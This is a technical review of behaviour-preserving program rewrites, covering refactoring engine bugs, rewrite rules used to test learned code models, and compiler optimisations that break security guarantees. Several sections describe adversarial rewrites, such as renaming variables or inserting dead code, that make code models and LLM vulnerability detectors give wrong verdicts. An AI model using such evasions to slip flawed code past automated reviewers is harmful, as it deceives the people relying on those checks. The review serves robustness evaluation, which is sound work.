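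Schäfer and de Moor (2010), in *Specifying and Implementing Refactorings*, argue that preconditions are unsuitable for much of this work because someone has to foresee every way a language's features can interact. Their engine records what each relevant name refers to, makes the edit, and checks whether every name still refers to the same thing. If one does not, the engine tries a longer name and abandons the edit if that fails. In the `price` example, it would detect that a reference to the global variable had become a reference to the parameter.

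The engine treats the flow of data in a similar way, by recording which assignments can supply the value that a variable has when the program reads it. The Java function below, adapted from one of their examples, computes the product of the numbers from 1 to n by calling itself:

```java
int product(int n) {
    if (n > 1) {
        int factor = n;
        return product(n - 1) * factor;
    }
    return 1;
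}
```

`product(4)` returns 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. Each call has its own `factor`. Suppose a programmer turns `factor` into a variable that belongs to the object, so that all the calls share it. Java evaluates `product(n - 1)` before it reads `factor`, and the inner calls leave `factor` set to 2. Every multiplication therefore uses 2, and `product(4)` returns 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Schäfer and de Moor found that Eclipse and IntelliJ both made this kind of change without reporting a problem. Their own engine rejects it, because the value read from `factor` can now come from an assignment in an inner call. If the expression were `factor * product(n - 1)`, each call would read `factor` before the inner calls changed it, and the engine would allow the refactoring.

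Schäfer also proved part of the method correct in Coq, the proof assistant in which CompCert's developers wrote their proof. Let p be a place in the program and d a declaration. Write accessₚ(d) for the name that the engine constructs to refer to d from p, and lookupₚ for Java's rule for finding what a name refers to. The proof shows, for a subset of Java, that

lookupₚ(accessₚ(d)) = d

whenever the engine finds a name at all. In other words, the new name leads back to the intended declaration. From there, Schäfer argues informally that each function in a renamed program behaves like its counterpart in the original, as long as the program does not use reflection or run several tasks at once. The price of this care was speed: the prototype took up to five seconds on some very small programs.

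### Testing the engines

Another approach is to run both versions of the program and compare the results. SafeRefactor, a tool by Soares and colleagues, first checks that the refactored program compiles. It then finds the functions that have the same name, parameters and return type in both versions, and generates random tests for them within a time limit. It runs these tests on each version and reports a change of behaviour if any result differs.

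Soares, Gheyi and Massoni (2013), in *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines*, used SafeRefactor to test refactoring engines. Another tool, JDolly, generated small Java programs by working through the possible combinations of a few classes, functions and variables. The team restricted these to programs with features that had caused trouble before, such as a class that replaces an inherited function. They applied nine or ten kinds of refactoring in each engine, including renaming and moving functions between classes, and assessed 153,444 transformations. They grouped the failures by likely cause, so that thousands of failures from one fault counted as a single bug.

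| Engine | Bugs that stop the program compiling | Bugs that change behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Eclipse JDT 3.7 | 16 | 18 |
| NetBeans 7.0.1 | 29 | 22 |
| JastAdd Refactoring Tools, 2010 version | 11 | 13 |
| JastAdd Refactoring Tools, 2011 version | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 57 | 63 |

The JastAdd tools come from Schäfer and de Moor's line of research. The tools' developers fixed every bug the team reported in the 2010 version, but the next version still had ten bugs that changed behaviour. Checking dependencies seems to have removed most of the compilation errors, but it did not ensure that the engine preserved behaviour.

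These counts cover distinct faults in programs chosen to provoke them, so they don't measure how often an ordinary refactoring goes wrong. They may also miss many faults. Almost every function that JDolly generated consisted of a single statement, so the study did not test extracting functions. Wang and colleagues add that SafeRefactor generates tests only for functions common to both versions, so it can miss a fault in a function whose form has changed. They cite a bug in an Eclipse command that detaches a function from its object. A program that had printed "Counter: 15" printed "Counter: 5" after the refactoring, and Eclipse gave no warning.

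*Systematic Testing of Refactoring Engines on Real Software Projects* reports 77 new bugs for Java and 43 for C, found by applying Eclipse's refactorings at many places in large, well-known open-source programs. The tests looked for refactorings that failed or left code that did not compile, so they would have missed code that compiled but behaved differently.

### Refactoring bugs since 2024

Wang and colleagues studied 518 bugs that developers had fixed in the refactoring engines of Eclipse, IntelliJ and NetBeans. The most common symptom was code that no longer compiled (242 bugs), followed by crashes (106) and changed behaviour (66, or about one in eight). The true share of behaviour changes may be higher, since users notice a compilation error at once but can overlook a wrong result. Commands that extract code accounted for 149 of the bugs, more than any other family. Faulty precondition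 checks caused 62, and Wang and colleagues note that preconditions need updating as Java gains new features. Nearly all the bugs (97.1 percent) appeared with the engine's default settings. The team also used the old reports to find 130 new bugs in the latest versions.

Gheyi and colleagues rebuilt 226 reported bugs from the same three environments as small before-and-after programs. In 41 of them, the refactored program compiled but behaved differently, and for each of these the team wrote a test that the original passes and the refactored version fails. They then asked language models to judge the refactorings. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, got 80.5 percent right on its first run, and GPT-5.4 got 93.8 percent. All 226 refactorings were faulty, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100 percent. These figures therefore don't measure how often the models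 would wrongly reject a correct refactoring.

A language model that refactors code writes new code instead of applying a fixed rule with preconditions. *REFINE* (2026) examined 450 refactored outputs from each of three model configurations. It compared the code before and after refactoring without running it, for example by checking whether the publicly visible functions and the error handling were still there. Between 81.8 and 90.0 percent of outputs passed the combined check, depending on the model. The weakest result was for important calls that test a condition or signal a failure, which only 57.1 percent of outputs kept in each configuration.

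*REFINE* points out that those percentages don't measure how often behaviour stayed unchanged. An output can keep every visible feature and still compute something different. It can also fail this kind of check without changing behaviour, for instance if the model moved a call into a new function. The results do show that code from a model needs a separate check before anyone treats it as equivalent to the original.

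### Proofs for compilers, tests for refactoring

A compiler engineer can often use a tool such as Alive2 to prove a local rewrite rule correct for every input of a given width. Refactoring tools rarely come with comparable proofs, mainly because a proof needs an exact account of what programs mean. LLVM's developers had to settle many questions about meaning for their intermediate representation, a far simpler language than Java. Schäfer found no formal account that covered all of Java, and considered even a workable definition of unchanged behaviour an unsolved problem. Opdyke's definition starts from a main function, but a library has none. Other programs can call any of a library's public functions, and renaming one breaks every caller the tool cannot see.

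Rowe, Férée and colleagues developed a mathematical account of a large part of OCaml to reason about when a renaming is correct. But in everyday work, programmers usually rely on the refactoring engine's preconditions and then run the project's own tests. Gheyi and colleagues cite research showing that those tests often do not exercise the refactored code adequately.

Someone who wants verified pairs to test an AI code reviewer can treat a failed test as being as conclusive as a counterexample from Alive2, provided the program gives the same result each time it runs. A passed test shows only that the two versions agreed on the inputs tried. Stronger evidence is sometimes easy to get. Schäfer and de Moor mention two ways of filling a list in Java that look different in the source code but compile to identical instructions, so no testing is needed to show that they behave the same.

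## Which rewrites have been used on learned code models, and do they preserve behaviour?

Researchers test learned code models with rewrites meant to change how a program is written but not what it does. Many of these rewrites come from compilers and refactoring tools. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 94 rewrites from 28 publications that presented them all as behaviour-preserving. They implemented 39 and found that 23 could change what a program does.

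### The published rules by family

Hort and colleagues say they sort the rules into six categories, but they name seven. The table gives a common rule from each category, the number of publications that used it, and what usually remains of the change after compilation.

| Family | Common rule | Publications (of 28) | What remains after compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Rename a variable | 25 | Nothing, for local variables |
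| Dead or bogus code | Add code that never runs | 12 | Usually nothing |
| Control flow | Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop | 9 | Usually nothing |
| Data and declaration | Add an element with no effect, such as + 0 | 5 | Nothing, for whole numbers |
| Function | Add a parameter to a function | 5 | Often the extra parameter |
| API | Read input through a different library function | 3 | A call to a different function |
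| Formatting | Add spaces | 2 | Nothing |

In the survey, "trivial" covers many kinds of small edits, including renaming. An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs.

A larger review, *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern. It counted 121 rules in 45 studies. Of those studies, 86.5 percent renamed identifiers (the names of variables, functions and so on), 64.5 percent inserted dead code and 58 percent changed the control flow. The number of rules in such surveys depends on how finely the authors divide them. Asgari and colleagues, for example, count 15 ways of renaming and 27 ways of inserting dead code.

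Two versions that differ only in comments, spacing, local names or unreachable code usually compile to identical instructions, so a tester can confirm that they behave alike by comparing the compiled code. The most widely used rewrite rules are therefore among the easiest to check, provided the code compiles. But C's `assert` prints the text and line number of a failed condition before stopping the program, so renaming a variable or adding a comment line can change that message. Compiled files also keep the names of functions that other files refer to, so renaming one of these functions changes the compiled file.

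Some rules in the catalogue change behaviour even when they work as intended. Rules in five of the 28 publications add print statements. Printed output is normally observable, so these rules preserve behaviour only if the definition of behaviour excludes printed output.

Other rules change the type of a variable, for example from a 32-bit to a 64-bit number. This can change the program's behaviour, because adding 1 to 4,294,967,295 gives 0 in an unsigned 32-bit variable and 4,294,967,296 in a 64-bit one. *COSET* (2019), a benchmark for models of code, includes a related change, replacing one type name with another from the same group. It calls this change "semantics-approximating" and keeps it separate from the rewrites it calls semantics-preserving.

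### From authorship attribution to the k-adversary

Some early work concerned authorship attribution, in which a model guesses from a program's style who wrote it. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring et al., 2019) draws on compiler engineering to build five families of rewrites that change a program's style without changing what it does. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020) describes attacks of this period as altering API usage, variable declarations, input and output style, and control flow.

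Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, studied models that predict a function's name or identify certain kinds of bug. They showed that small changes, such as renaming a variable or adding dead code, could make these models give a wrong answer. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested vulnerability detectors with 11 rewrite rules, aiming to cover every type of rewrite in common use.

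Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) formally stated the general problem in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*. In research on images, an adversary may make only changes too small for a person to see. Code has no equivalent of an invisible change, so they require the rewritten program to behave like the original.

Their adversary has a set of permitted rules and may apply k of them in sequence. Let x be a program, y the right answer for it, and w the learned parameters of the model. The loss L(w, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The k-adversary looks for

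max L(w, q(x), y), over all q in Qᵏ,

where Qᵏ contains every sequence of k rules together with the choices each rule needs, such as a new name. The adversary succeeds if the model's prediction changes.

The number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used eight rules, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of five, before counting the choice of names. They also proved that finding the best sequence is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input. In practice, researchers search a small part of the space, so a harmful sequence may exist even if they don't find one. Any they do find shows a failure of the model, provided the rewrites were valid.

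Verdict invariance is the much stronger requirement that no k-adversary succeeds for any k, starting from any program the reviewer is meant to handle. Testing single rewrites on a sample of programs cannot establish this, even for k = 2, because the second rule is applied to the first rule's output, which was probably not in the sample.

Other researchers have run tests without an adversary. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested agents that fix reported bugs in whole software projects. They chose rewrite rules and the places to apply them at random, without using the model's responses. They describe their results as lower bounds on the possible effect, because an adversary that used those responses could only do more damage.

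### How these rules differ from compiler and refactoring rules

*COSET* divides its semantics-preserving rewrites into compiler optimisations and refactorings. Both are meant to improve a program, but researchers can also test a model with rewrites that do not.

| | Compiler rules | Refactoring rules | Rules for testing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A faster or smaller program | Code that people can understand and maintain | A program that looks different to a model |
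| Level of code | Mostly an intermediate representation | Source code, often across many files | Source code, often a single function |
| Direction | Towards cheaper code | Towards code that a programmer finds clearer | Towards any different code, including longer or odder code |
| Stated precondition | Part of the rule | Built into the refactoring engine, with known gaps | Sometimes explicit, often missing or incomplete |
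| Evidence of safety | Proofs for many local rules, plus tests | Precondition checks and tests, with few proofs | Parsing, compilation, inspection or tests, with few proofs |

Testers often apply a compiler's rules in reverse. For example, they may add dead code, which a compiler would delete, or turn 5 back into 2 + 3. Refinement is one-way, as the (x * 2) / 2 example showed, so a tester who reverses a proved rule needs a new proof.

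Preconditions are easy to leave out when a rule looks obvious. Replacing `a + b` with `b + a` is safe for whole numbers, but in Java and Python the plus sign also joins text, so the swap can turn "nightclub" into "clubnight". Some studies replace `i++` with `++i`. Both add 1 to `i`, and they are interchangeable if nothing uses the expression's value. But if `i` is 4, `a = i++` sets `a` to 4, while `a = ++i` sets it to 5.

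Even the standard example of a safe rewrite has a precondition. Asgari and colleagues write that exchanging a `for` loop for a `while` loop "guarantees that the functionality of the code remains unchanged". That is true of the `sum` function at the start of this report, but it is not true of every loop. The following C code counts the elements of a list that are not zero:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
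    if (v[i] == 0)
        continue;
    count++;
}
```

The usual recipe puts the first step before the loop and the update, `i++`, at the end of the body:

```c
int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    if (v[i] == 0)
        continue;
    count++;
    i++;
}
```

For the list 3, 0, 5, the first version counts two elements, but the second loops forever at the zero. In a `for` loop, `continue` skips to the update, but in the `while` loop it jumps back to the test, so `i` never moves past the zero.

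In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote 51 rewrite rules to test clone detectors, which are models that judge whether two pieces of code do the same job. Each rule has its own conditions. The loop rule has to preserve the update when a `continue` occurs, and it leaves the loop alone if it cannot handle the control flow. The rules check their conditions again before each edit, because an earlier edit may have changed the surrounding code.

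Many other studies give less detail. Asgari and colleagues note that studies vary in how fully they define identifier renaming, the most popular rewrite. Anyone reusing a rule may have to infer its preconditions from the code that implements it, or discover them when the rule goes wrong.

### Why 23 of 39 rules failed

Hort and colleagues wanted to know whether rewrites could make defect detectors more accurate. A detector would judge several versions of the same function, and some form of vote would decide the final verdict. They needed working rules for C and C++. Code was available for 19 of the 28 publications, and seven of those had rules for C or C++. They took the 39 rules from the four publications that offered more than one rule, including those by Quiring and colleagues and by Risse and Böhme.

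They applied the rules to functions from Devign, the standard C dataset described earlier, and compared up to 20 rewritten functions per rule with the originals by hand. They excluded a rule if they found a single error. Only 16 rules passed, and these came from three of the four publications.

One faulty rule moved the declaration of a variable into a loop. The C code below is a simple case in which such a move goes wrong. Before the rewrite, two loops share the variable `i`:

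```c
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) total += v[i];
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) total += w[i];
```

After the rewrite, `i` exists only in the first loop:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) total += v[i];
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) total += w[i];
```

The second loop now refers to a variable that doesn't exist, so the code no longer compiles. If the file also has a global variable called `i`, the result is worse, because the code compiles and the second loop overwrites the global variable. Renaming a variable with a refactoring tool can cause the same kind of capture. A refactoring engine would normally look for other uses of `i` before moving its declaration.

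Another rule renamed variables without allowing for assembly code (processor-specific instructions), which C programmers can embed in a function and which some Devign functions contain. Hort and colleagues suggest that the original researchers missed these cases because they worked with different datasets. Some rules also needed a whole file, or a second file whose style was to be imitated, but Devign provides only isolated functions.

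The 59 percent is a share of rules, not of rewritten programs in the literature. A rule that works on 19 functions out of 20 counts as a failure here, and some of the failed rules may have worked well on the code they were written for. The count also includes errors that a compiler would catch at once. Still, the result shows that a rule from a published study can fail on new code, even if the study describes it as behaviour-preserving.

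The 16 surviving rules may not be safe either. If a rule goes wrong on 5 percent of functions, the chance that 20 randomly chosen functions all look correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Twenty correct results rule out only an error rate above about 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Hort and colleagues acknowledge that more extensive checks might expose further faults, and recommend a shared collection of rules with proofs of correctness.

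Many of the remaining rewrites were also of limited use. The four that applied to every function in the Devign test set changed spacing, comments or dead code. Most of the others rarely applied, and some could change only three of the 2,732 functions.

### What counts as evidence

Studies define behaviour-preserving rewrites in much the same way but accept very different evidence. Mahmud and colleagues, for example, define equivalence as agreement on every possible input, but in practice they check whether both versions give the same result on each of a project's own tests. The faulty `while` loop above shows what each kind of evidence can miss.

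The weakest common check is whether the new code parses, meaning that it follows the grammar of the programming language, as the faulty loop does. Some early rewrites fail even this check. *CodeAttack* (2022) reports that only 60 percent of its altered Java programs were syntactically correct, along with 70 percent of those in C# and 76 percent of those in Python. For 5,742 rewritten Java fragments, Xu and colleagues could check only parsing, because the dataset lacked the classes and libraries needed to compile them.

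Compilation is a stricter check that catches missing variables and mismatched types, but the faulty loop would still compile. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) defines the "valid rate" of its rewrites as the share that compile, so a valid rewrite may still behave differently from the original.

Sun, Oprea and Wong described their edits as "semantics-preserving" in the title of a January 2026 paper. By May they had retitled it *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026), which matches their evidence. They ran a parser on 5,000 functions and a compiler on the 1,434 that could be compiled, and they write that "formal runtime-equivalence is not asserted". The compiler check was worth doing, since about 9 percent of the compilable functions stopped compiling after renaming.

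Some studies also have people or language models judge whether the rewrites preserve behaviour. *NatGVD* (2025), a study of vulnerability detectors, compiled every rewritten file, and two of its researchers compared 100 randomly chosen files with the originals. They found no change in behaviour. A random sample of that size rules out an error rate above about 3 percent, but only if the two readers would have noticed every error, and the loop above shows that errors can be easy to miss.

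In *CODEMORPH*, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a language model carry out 26 kinds of rewrite. They compiled the results and asked three language models whether the new code was equivalent to the old. These models can make mistakes, as the language models did in the refactoring study by Gheyi and colleagues. They may also make the same mistakes as each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent checks.

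Running both versions on the same inputs gives more direct evidence. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) treats two programs as equivalent if they pass the same unit tests. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) describes a system that generates new rewrite rules and tries each one on programming-contest programs, which are self-contained and easy to run. The researchers discard a rule if it changes any program's behaviour. But contest programs are unlikely to contain features such as embedded assembly, so a rule can pass and still change the behaviour of production code.

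Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, used solutions to puzzles from LeetCode, a website that checks submitted programs automatically. They could check a rewritten solution by resubmitting it. Earlier authorship attribution datasets had no tests, so researchers could not easily check whether a rewrite had kept the program's logic.

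A behaviour-preserving rewrite of a buggy program should still have the bug, so it shouldn't be required to pass every test. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) keeps a rewrite of a faulty program only if it fails the same tests as the original. This rule is sensible, but two programs can fail the same test in different ways. For example, one might return the wrong number while the other crashes.

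Xu and colleagues compiled 3,212 rewritten programs from two further datasets without a failure. They then compared 1,165 programs with their originals on a total of 5,282 inputs and found no differences. Mahmud and colleagues tested their 14 rules on three large Python projects, which together have nearly 43,000 tests. They applied one rule at a time, at every place it fitted, and every test gave the same result as before. They note that this is not a proof, because the tests may never run some of the rewritten code. The faulty loop, for example, would pass any test whose list contains no zero.

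Mahmud and colleagues then combined several rules in each rewritten project without running the tests again. They correctly reason that a sequence of steps preserves behaviour if each step does, but they have shown only that each rule passed the tests on three projects. Even if each of five rules were valid for 98 percent of programs, all five would be valid for only about 90 percent (0.98⁵), assuming the errors were independent.

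A proof is the strongest evidence that a rewrite preserves behaviour, but proofs are rare in this literature. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) gives an example, though it does not come from work on testing learned models. As in translation validation, an optimiser proposes rewrites and a separate checker decides whether to accept each one. The checker accepted at least one rewrite in 283 of 300 projects. The researchers also switched off the checker's side conditions, which act as preconditions, and found that they had been catching real errors.

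A tester could use a checker of this kind, or Alive2, to take rewrite rules even from a careless study and keep only the pairs it proves equivalent. The proof still depends on how equivalence is defined. If the definition ignores printed output, for example, the checker will accept an added print statement.

### How invalid rewrites distort a robustness score

Suppose a tester measures how often a reviewer's verdict flips, and a fraction u of the pairs are invalid because the rewrite changed the program's behaviour. Let a be the flip rate on the valid pairs and b the flip rate on the invalid ones. The tester wants to know a but measures

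m = (1 − u)a + ub,

so the error in the measurement is m − a = u(b − a). The score makes the reviewer look less stable than it is when b is larger than a, and more stable when b is smaller.

A reviewer that detects when a rewrite has broken something might flip its verdict on 5 percent of valid pairs and 60 percent of invalid ones. If 20 percent of the pairs are invalid, the measured flip rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 percent, more than three times the 5 percent rate on valid pairs. Most of the recorded flips are then correct responses to a change in the program.

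A less attentive reviewer could flip on 30 percent of valid pairs, perhaps because it relies on variable names, and on only 5 percent of invalid ones. Its measured rate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 percent. It appears more stable than it is because the test counts the new bugs it misses as consistency.

Testers can't correct the score by multiplying it by the share of valid rewrites, because that lowers every score, whether the invalid pairs had raised or lowered it. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* uses an adjustment of this kind. It defines the "success rate" of an attack as the relative drop in performance times the valid rate. For the two reviewers above, this would give 12.8 percent when the correct figure is 5, and 20 percent when it is 30. Removing the invalid pairs does correct the score, but the tester has to know which ones they are.

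Accuracy scores have a similar weakness because researchers usually give the rewritten program the same label as the original. If a rewrite accidentally removes a flaw, a detector is marked wrong for calling the new version safe and marked right for still reporting the flaw.

When a rewrite rule doesn't apply to a program, the reviewer gets the same code twice and will usually give the same verdict. Rules that often don't apply therefore make the reviewer look more robust than it is. For this reason, Xu and colleagues report results both for the whole test set and for only the pairs that a rewrite changed.

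A rewrite can also be valid but unlike anything a programmer would write. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked ten developers to judge 1,178 rewrites of code with real bugs, and the developers considered about 60 percent natural and 20 percent unnatural. When the researchers tested bug-repair models, natural rewrites accounted for only 52.4 percent of the inputs on which the models proved unreliable. A test that includes every rewrite may therefore poorly measure how a model handles ordinary differences in style. Unnatural rewrites still matter if someone may be trying to mislead the model, since that person doesn't need to write natural code.

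Invalid pairs also weaken the earlier guarantee that a flip rate of d means an error rate of at least d/2. If up to a fraction u of the pairs may be invalid, the tester knows only that at least d − u of the pairs are valid and show a flip, so the minimum error rate falls to (d − u)/2. If d is 20 percent and u is 10 percent, the minimum is 5 percent instead of 10. If u is also 20 percent, the minimum is zero, and the flip rate no longer proves that the reviewer made any mistake.

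## Which properties must a rewrite preserve for a security verdict to carry over?

A rewrite can preserve all the behaviour that a checker compares and still change what an attacker can do. This often happens in C, where many vulnerabilities are undefined behaviour. Refinement lets the new program do anything on inputs for which the old program's behaviour was undefined, so a correct compiler may keep a flaw, remove it or expose it.

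### A guard that disappears

The C function below adds 100 to a number and tries to reject numbers that are too large:

```c
int with_margin(int x) {
    if (x + 100 < x)
        return -1;      /* too large */
    return x + 100;
}
```

The guard relies on overflow wrapping around. The largest 32-bit signed number is 2147483647, so if x is 2147483600, then x + 100 is 2147483700, which does not fit. With wrapping, the result is 2147483700 − 4294967296 = −2147483596. That is less than x, so the guard fires and the function returns −1. The same happens for each of the 100 largest values of x.

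But signed overflow is undefined in C, so a compiler may treat `x + 100 < x` as always false and delete the test, leaving only `return x + 100`. On an ordinary processor, the function now returns −2147483596 for the input above, and the test no longer protects a caller that uses the result as a size or a position.

The two versions agree on every input that does not cause overflow, and both overflow on the same 100 inputs. Under the C standard, each therefore refines the other, so they pass even the two-way check described earlier as a fair test of verdict invariance.

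Whether the two versions share a flaw depends on which rules define the code's meaning. Under the C standard, the guard never worked, so a reviewer should flag both versions. Under the GCC compiler's `-fwrapv` option, which makes signed addition wrap, the guarded version is safe and the other is not. A checker that assumed wrapping would reject the pair, with x = 2147483600 as a counterexample.

A programmer can repair the guard by checking `x > INT_MAX - 100` before adding, where `INT_MAX` is the largest value an `int` can hold. The repaired function differs from the original only where the original was undefined, so the repair is a valid refinement. A one-way checker would accept this security fix as a behaviour-preserving rewrite, and a reviewer that noticed the fix would lose marks on a test built on that checker.

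### Optimisation-unstable code

Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, call code like the first guard optimisation-unstable. They compare the C standard with an imaginary dialect, C⋆, which gives undefined operations the meaning many programmers expect, such as wrapping. Code is unstable if a compiler could legally replace it under C but not under C⋆. Their tool, Stack, looks for such code by simplifying a program twice, first without and then with the assumption that undefined behaviour never occurs. It reports any code that it can simplify only the second time.

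Developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs that the team found with Stack, including 32 in the Linux kernel. The team also ran Stack on the 8,575 packages containing C or C++ code in a release of Debian, a Linux distribution. It reported unstable code in 3,471 of them, or about 40 percent. A package with unstable code is not necessarily vulnerable, because some unstable checks are redundant and others still work with existing compilers.

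Of the 68 reports for the Postgres database, nine led to prompt fixes after the team showed how to crash the database. Another 29 concerned checks that at least one compiler already deleted, and four concerned harmless redundant code. The team called the remaining 26 "time bombs" because a future compiler might delete the checks, although none they tested did.

Wang and colleagues also tried the test x + 100 < x on 12 compilers. Eight deleted it in the newest versions tested, two of them even at the lowest optimisation level. Clang, LLVM's C compiler, kept the test in its 2009 version but deleted it in its 2013 version. Upgrading the compiler can therefore make the same source file exploitable, so an auditor has to hold the compiler and its options constant along with the rest of the context c.

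A correct optimisation can make an existing flaw worse, as happened with a bug in the Linux kernel. The code read a field through a pointer and only afterwards checked whether the pointer was null (pointing to nothing). Normally a null pointer would have stopped the process at the read, and if the read had succeeded, the check would have caught the problem. But GCC treats a pointer that has already been used as non-null, so it deleted the check. An attacker could then exploit the bug to gain extra privileges.

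Optimisation can also remove a hazard, as it does when (x * 2) / 2 becomes x.

### The correctness-security gap

Undefined behaviour accounts for only some of these cases. D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, describe standard optimisations that preserve a program's function but break a security guarantee in its source code. Other researchers had formally proved many of these optimisations correct. Several of the example source programs have no undefined behaviour.

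In the earlier password example, a function computes a hash (a fixed-length code derived from the password) and then overwrites the password with zeros. The compiler may delete the overwrite as dead code. If it does, the function still returns the right hash, but the password stays in memory, where a bug elsewhere in the program could expose it.

Inlining can have a similar effect without deleting anything. If the compiler copies the password function into a longer function that calls it, the password's storage may last until the longer function returns. Code motion can also put a secret in memory when it should not be there. In one example, the source code stores a secret value only if the program has the right privileges. The optimised code always stores the secret, then replaces it with 0 if the privileges are missing. The final value is the same, but the secret is briefly in memory during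 an unprivileged run.

Timing can change too. A programmer may write two branches that do the same amount of arithmetic so that an observer cannot tell from the running time which one ran. If one branch repeats a calculation, the compiler may do it once and reuse the result, which makes that branch faster and lets the observer tell the two apart.

D'Silva and colleagues argue that correctness proofs miss these effects because they model the program but not the machine it runs on. In a typical proof, a function's local variables cease to exist when it returns, and time and power use are not modelled. They propose stating exactly what the attacker can observe. Whether two programs are equivalent always depends on what an observer can see, even when no observer is specified. In their example, one program sets x to 5 and y to x + 1, and another sets x to 3 and y to x + 3. Someone who sees only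 the final y gets 6 from both and cannot tell them apart, but someone who also sees x can.

Later work shows that the gap causes real bugs. In *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined 4,827 compiler bug reports and Linux patches and confirmed 122 security bugs that correct compilers had introduced. In 60 of these the compiler had deleted security-related code, in 21 it had left sensitive data exposed, and in five it had broken a timing guarantee. After a compiler deleted one overwrite, Linux developers switched to a special wiping function, which they later had to patch twice, once because of GCC and once because of Clang.

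Xu and colleagues note that compiler developers usually close such reports as "INVALID" because the compiler has followed the language standard. Programmers reply that they cannot be expected to know every assumption a compiler makes. Whoever ought to fix the problem, a reviewer can usefully warn that a guard or an overwrite may not survive compilation.

### Compilers that preserve a security property

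Some researchers have addressed the gap by proving that a compiler preserves both behaviour and a particular security property. This field is called secure compilation, and much of its best-developed work concerns timing.

A password check shows why timing needs a separate proof. Suppose a program compares a guess with a password of eight lower-case letters, one letter at a time, and stops at the first mismatch. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible passwords. But an attacker who can tell from the running time how many letters were right can find them one at a time, with at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses. A version that always compares all eight letters gives the same answers as the first without revealing how many letters matched. A checker that ignores time would accept either version as a replacement for the other.

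Cryptographers protect secrets with a rule called constant-time programming: a program must not let a secret decide which branch it takes or which memory address it uses. Let L(p, i) be the sequence of branches and addresses when program p runs on input i. Then p is constant-time if

L(p, i₁) = L(p, i₂)

for every two inputs i₁ and i₂ that differ only in their secret parts. This definition compares two runs of one program. Refinement compares the results of two programs on one input, so a proof of refinement does not settle whether either program is constant-time. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, a survey of machine-checked security proofs, states the general point: the refinement relation behind compiler correctness does not preserve security properties.

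*Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (Barthe, Blazy and colleagues, 2020) proves in Coq that CompCert turns constant-time source programs into constant-time machine code, once some of its passes are slightly modified. The theorem covers only programs without undefined behaviour, so it does not help with the overflow guard.

The theorem also leaves out speculative execution, in which a processor predicts the outcome of a branch and runs ahead before checking the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work, but this can leave traces that reveal secrets, as in the Spectre attacks. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small compiler preserves a stricter property that covers such leaks. That compiler is based on critical passes of the compiler for Jasmin, a language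 for cryptographic code.

Other proofs cover different kinds of attacker. The Jasmin compiler can now make a sensitive function overwrite its working memory before returning, which protects against someone who can read that memory afterwards. *Full abstraction*, a more general goal, requires that two source programs are indistinguishable exactly when their compiled versions are. Even that can be too weak, and Barthe cites a fully abstract compiler that fails to protect secrets. *SECOMP* (2024) aims for guarantees about C programs divided into compartments that hold even when hostile code runs alongside the program. It treats these as separate from guarantees against someone who only watches the program's timing.

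A compiler can also add protection that the source code lacks. In *FreeSBee*, Ganz, Knothe and colleagues (2026) built a CompCert pass that removes branches on secrets by calculating both outcomes and selecting the right one. When they tested it on an electronic door opener that uses encryption, the standard deviation of the decryption time fell from 78.8 to 19.3 processor cycles. Some of the remaining variation still appeared to depend on secrets, and the team also had to change the source code to address it. The protection slowed decryption, which in their simplest timing model went from between 64,100 and 105,600 cycles to a constant 200,100.

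### Preserving and reflecting

A proof that a compiler preserves the constant-time property works in one direction. If the original has no leak, neither does the output, but the output may lack a leak that the original had. That is enough for a compiler, since removing a leak does no harm, but an auditor needs both directions, as with refinement.

*Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis* (Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) covers the converse of preservation. A rewrite *reflects* constant-time if a leak-free output implies a leak-free original. A rewrite that both preserves and reflects constant-time is *transparent*, meaning it neither adds nor removes leaks.

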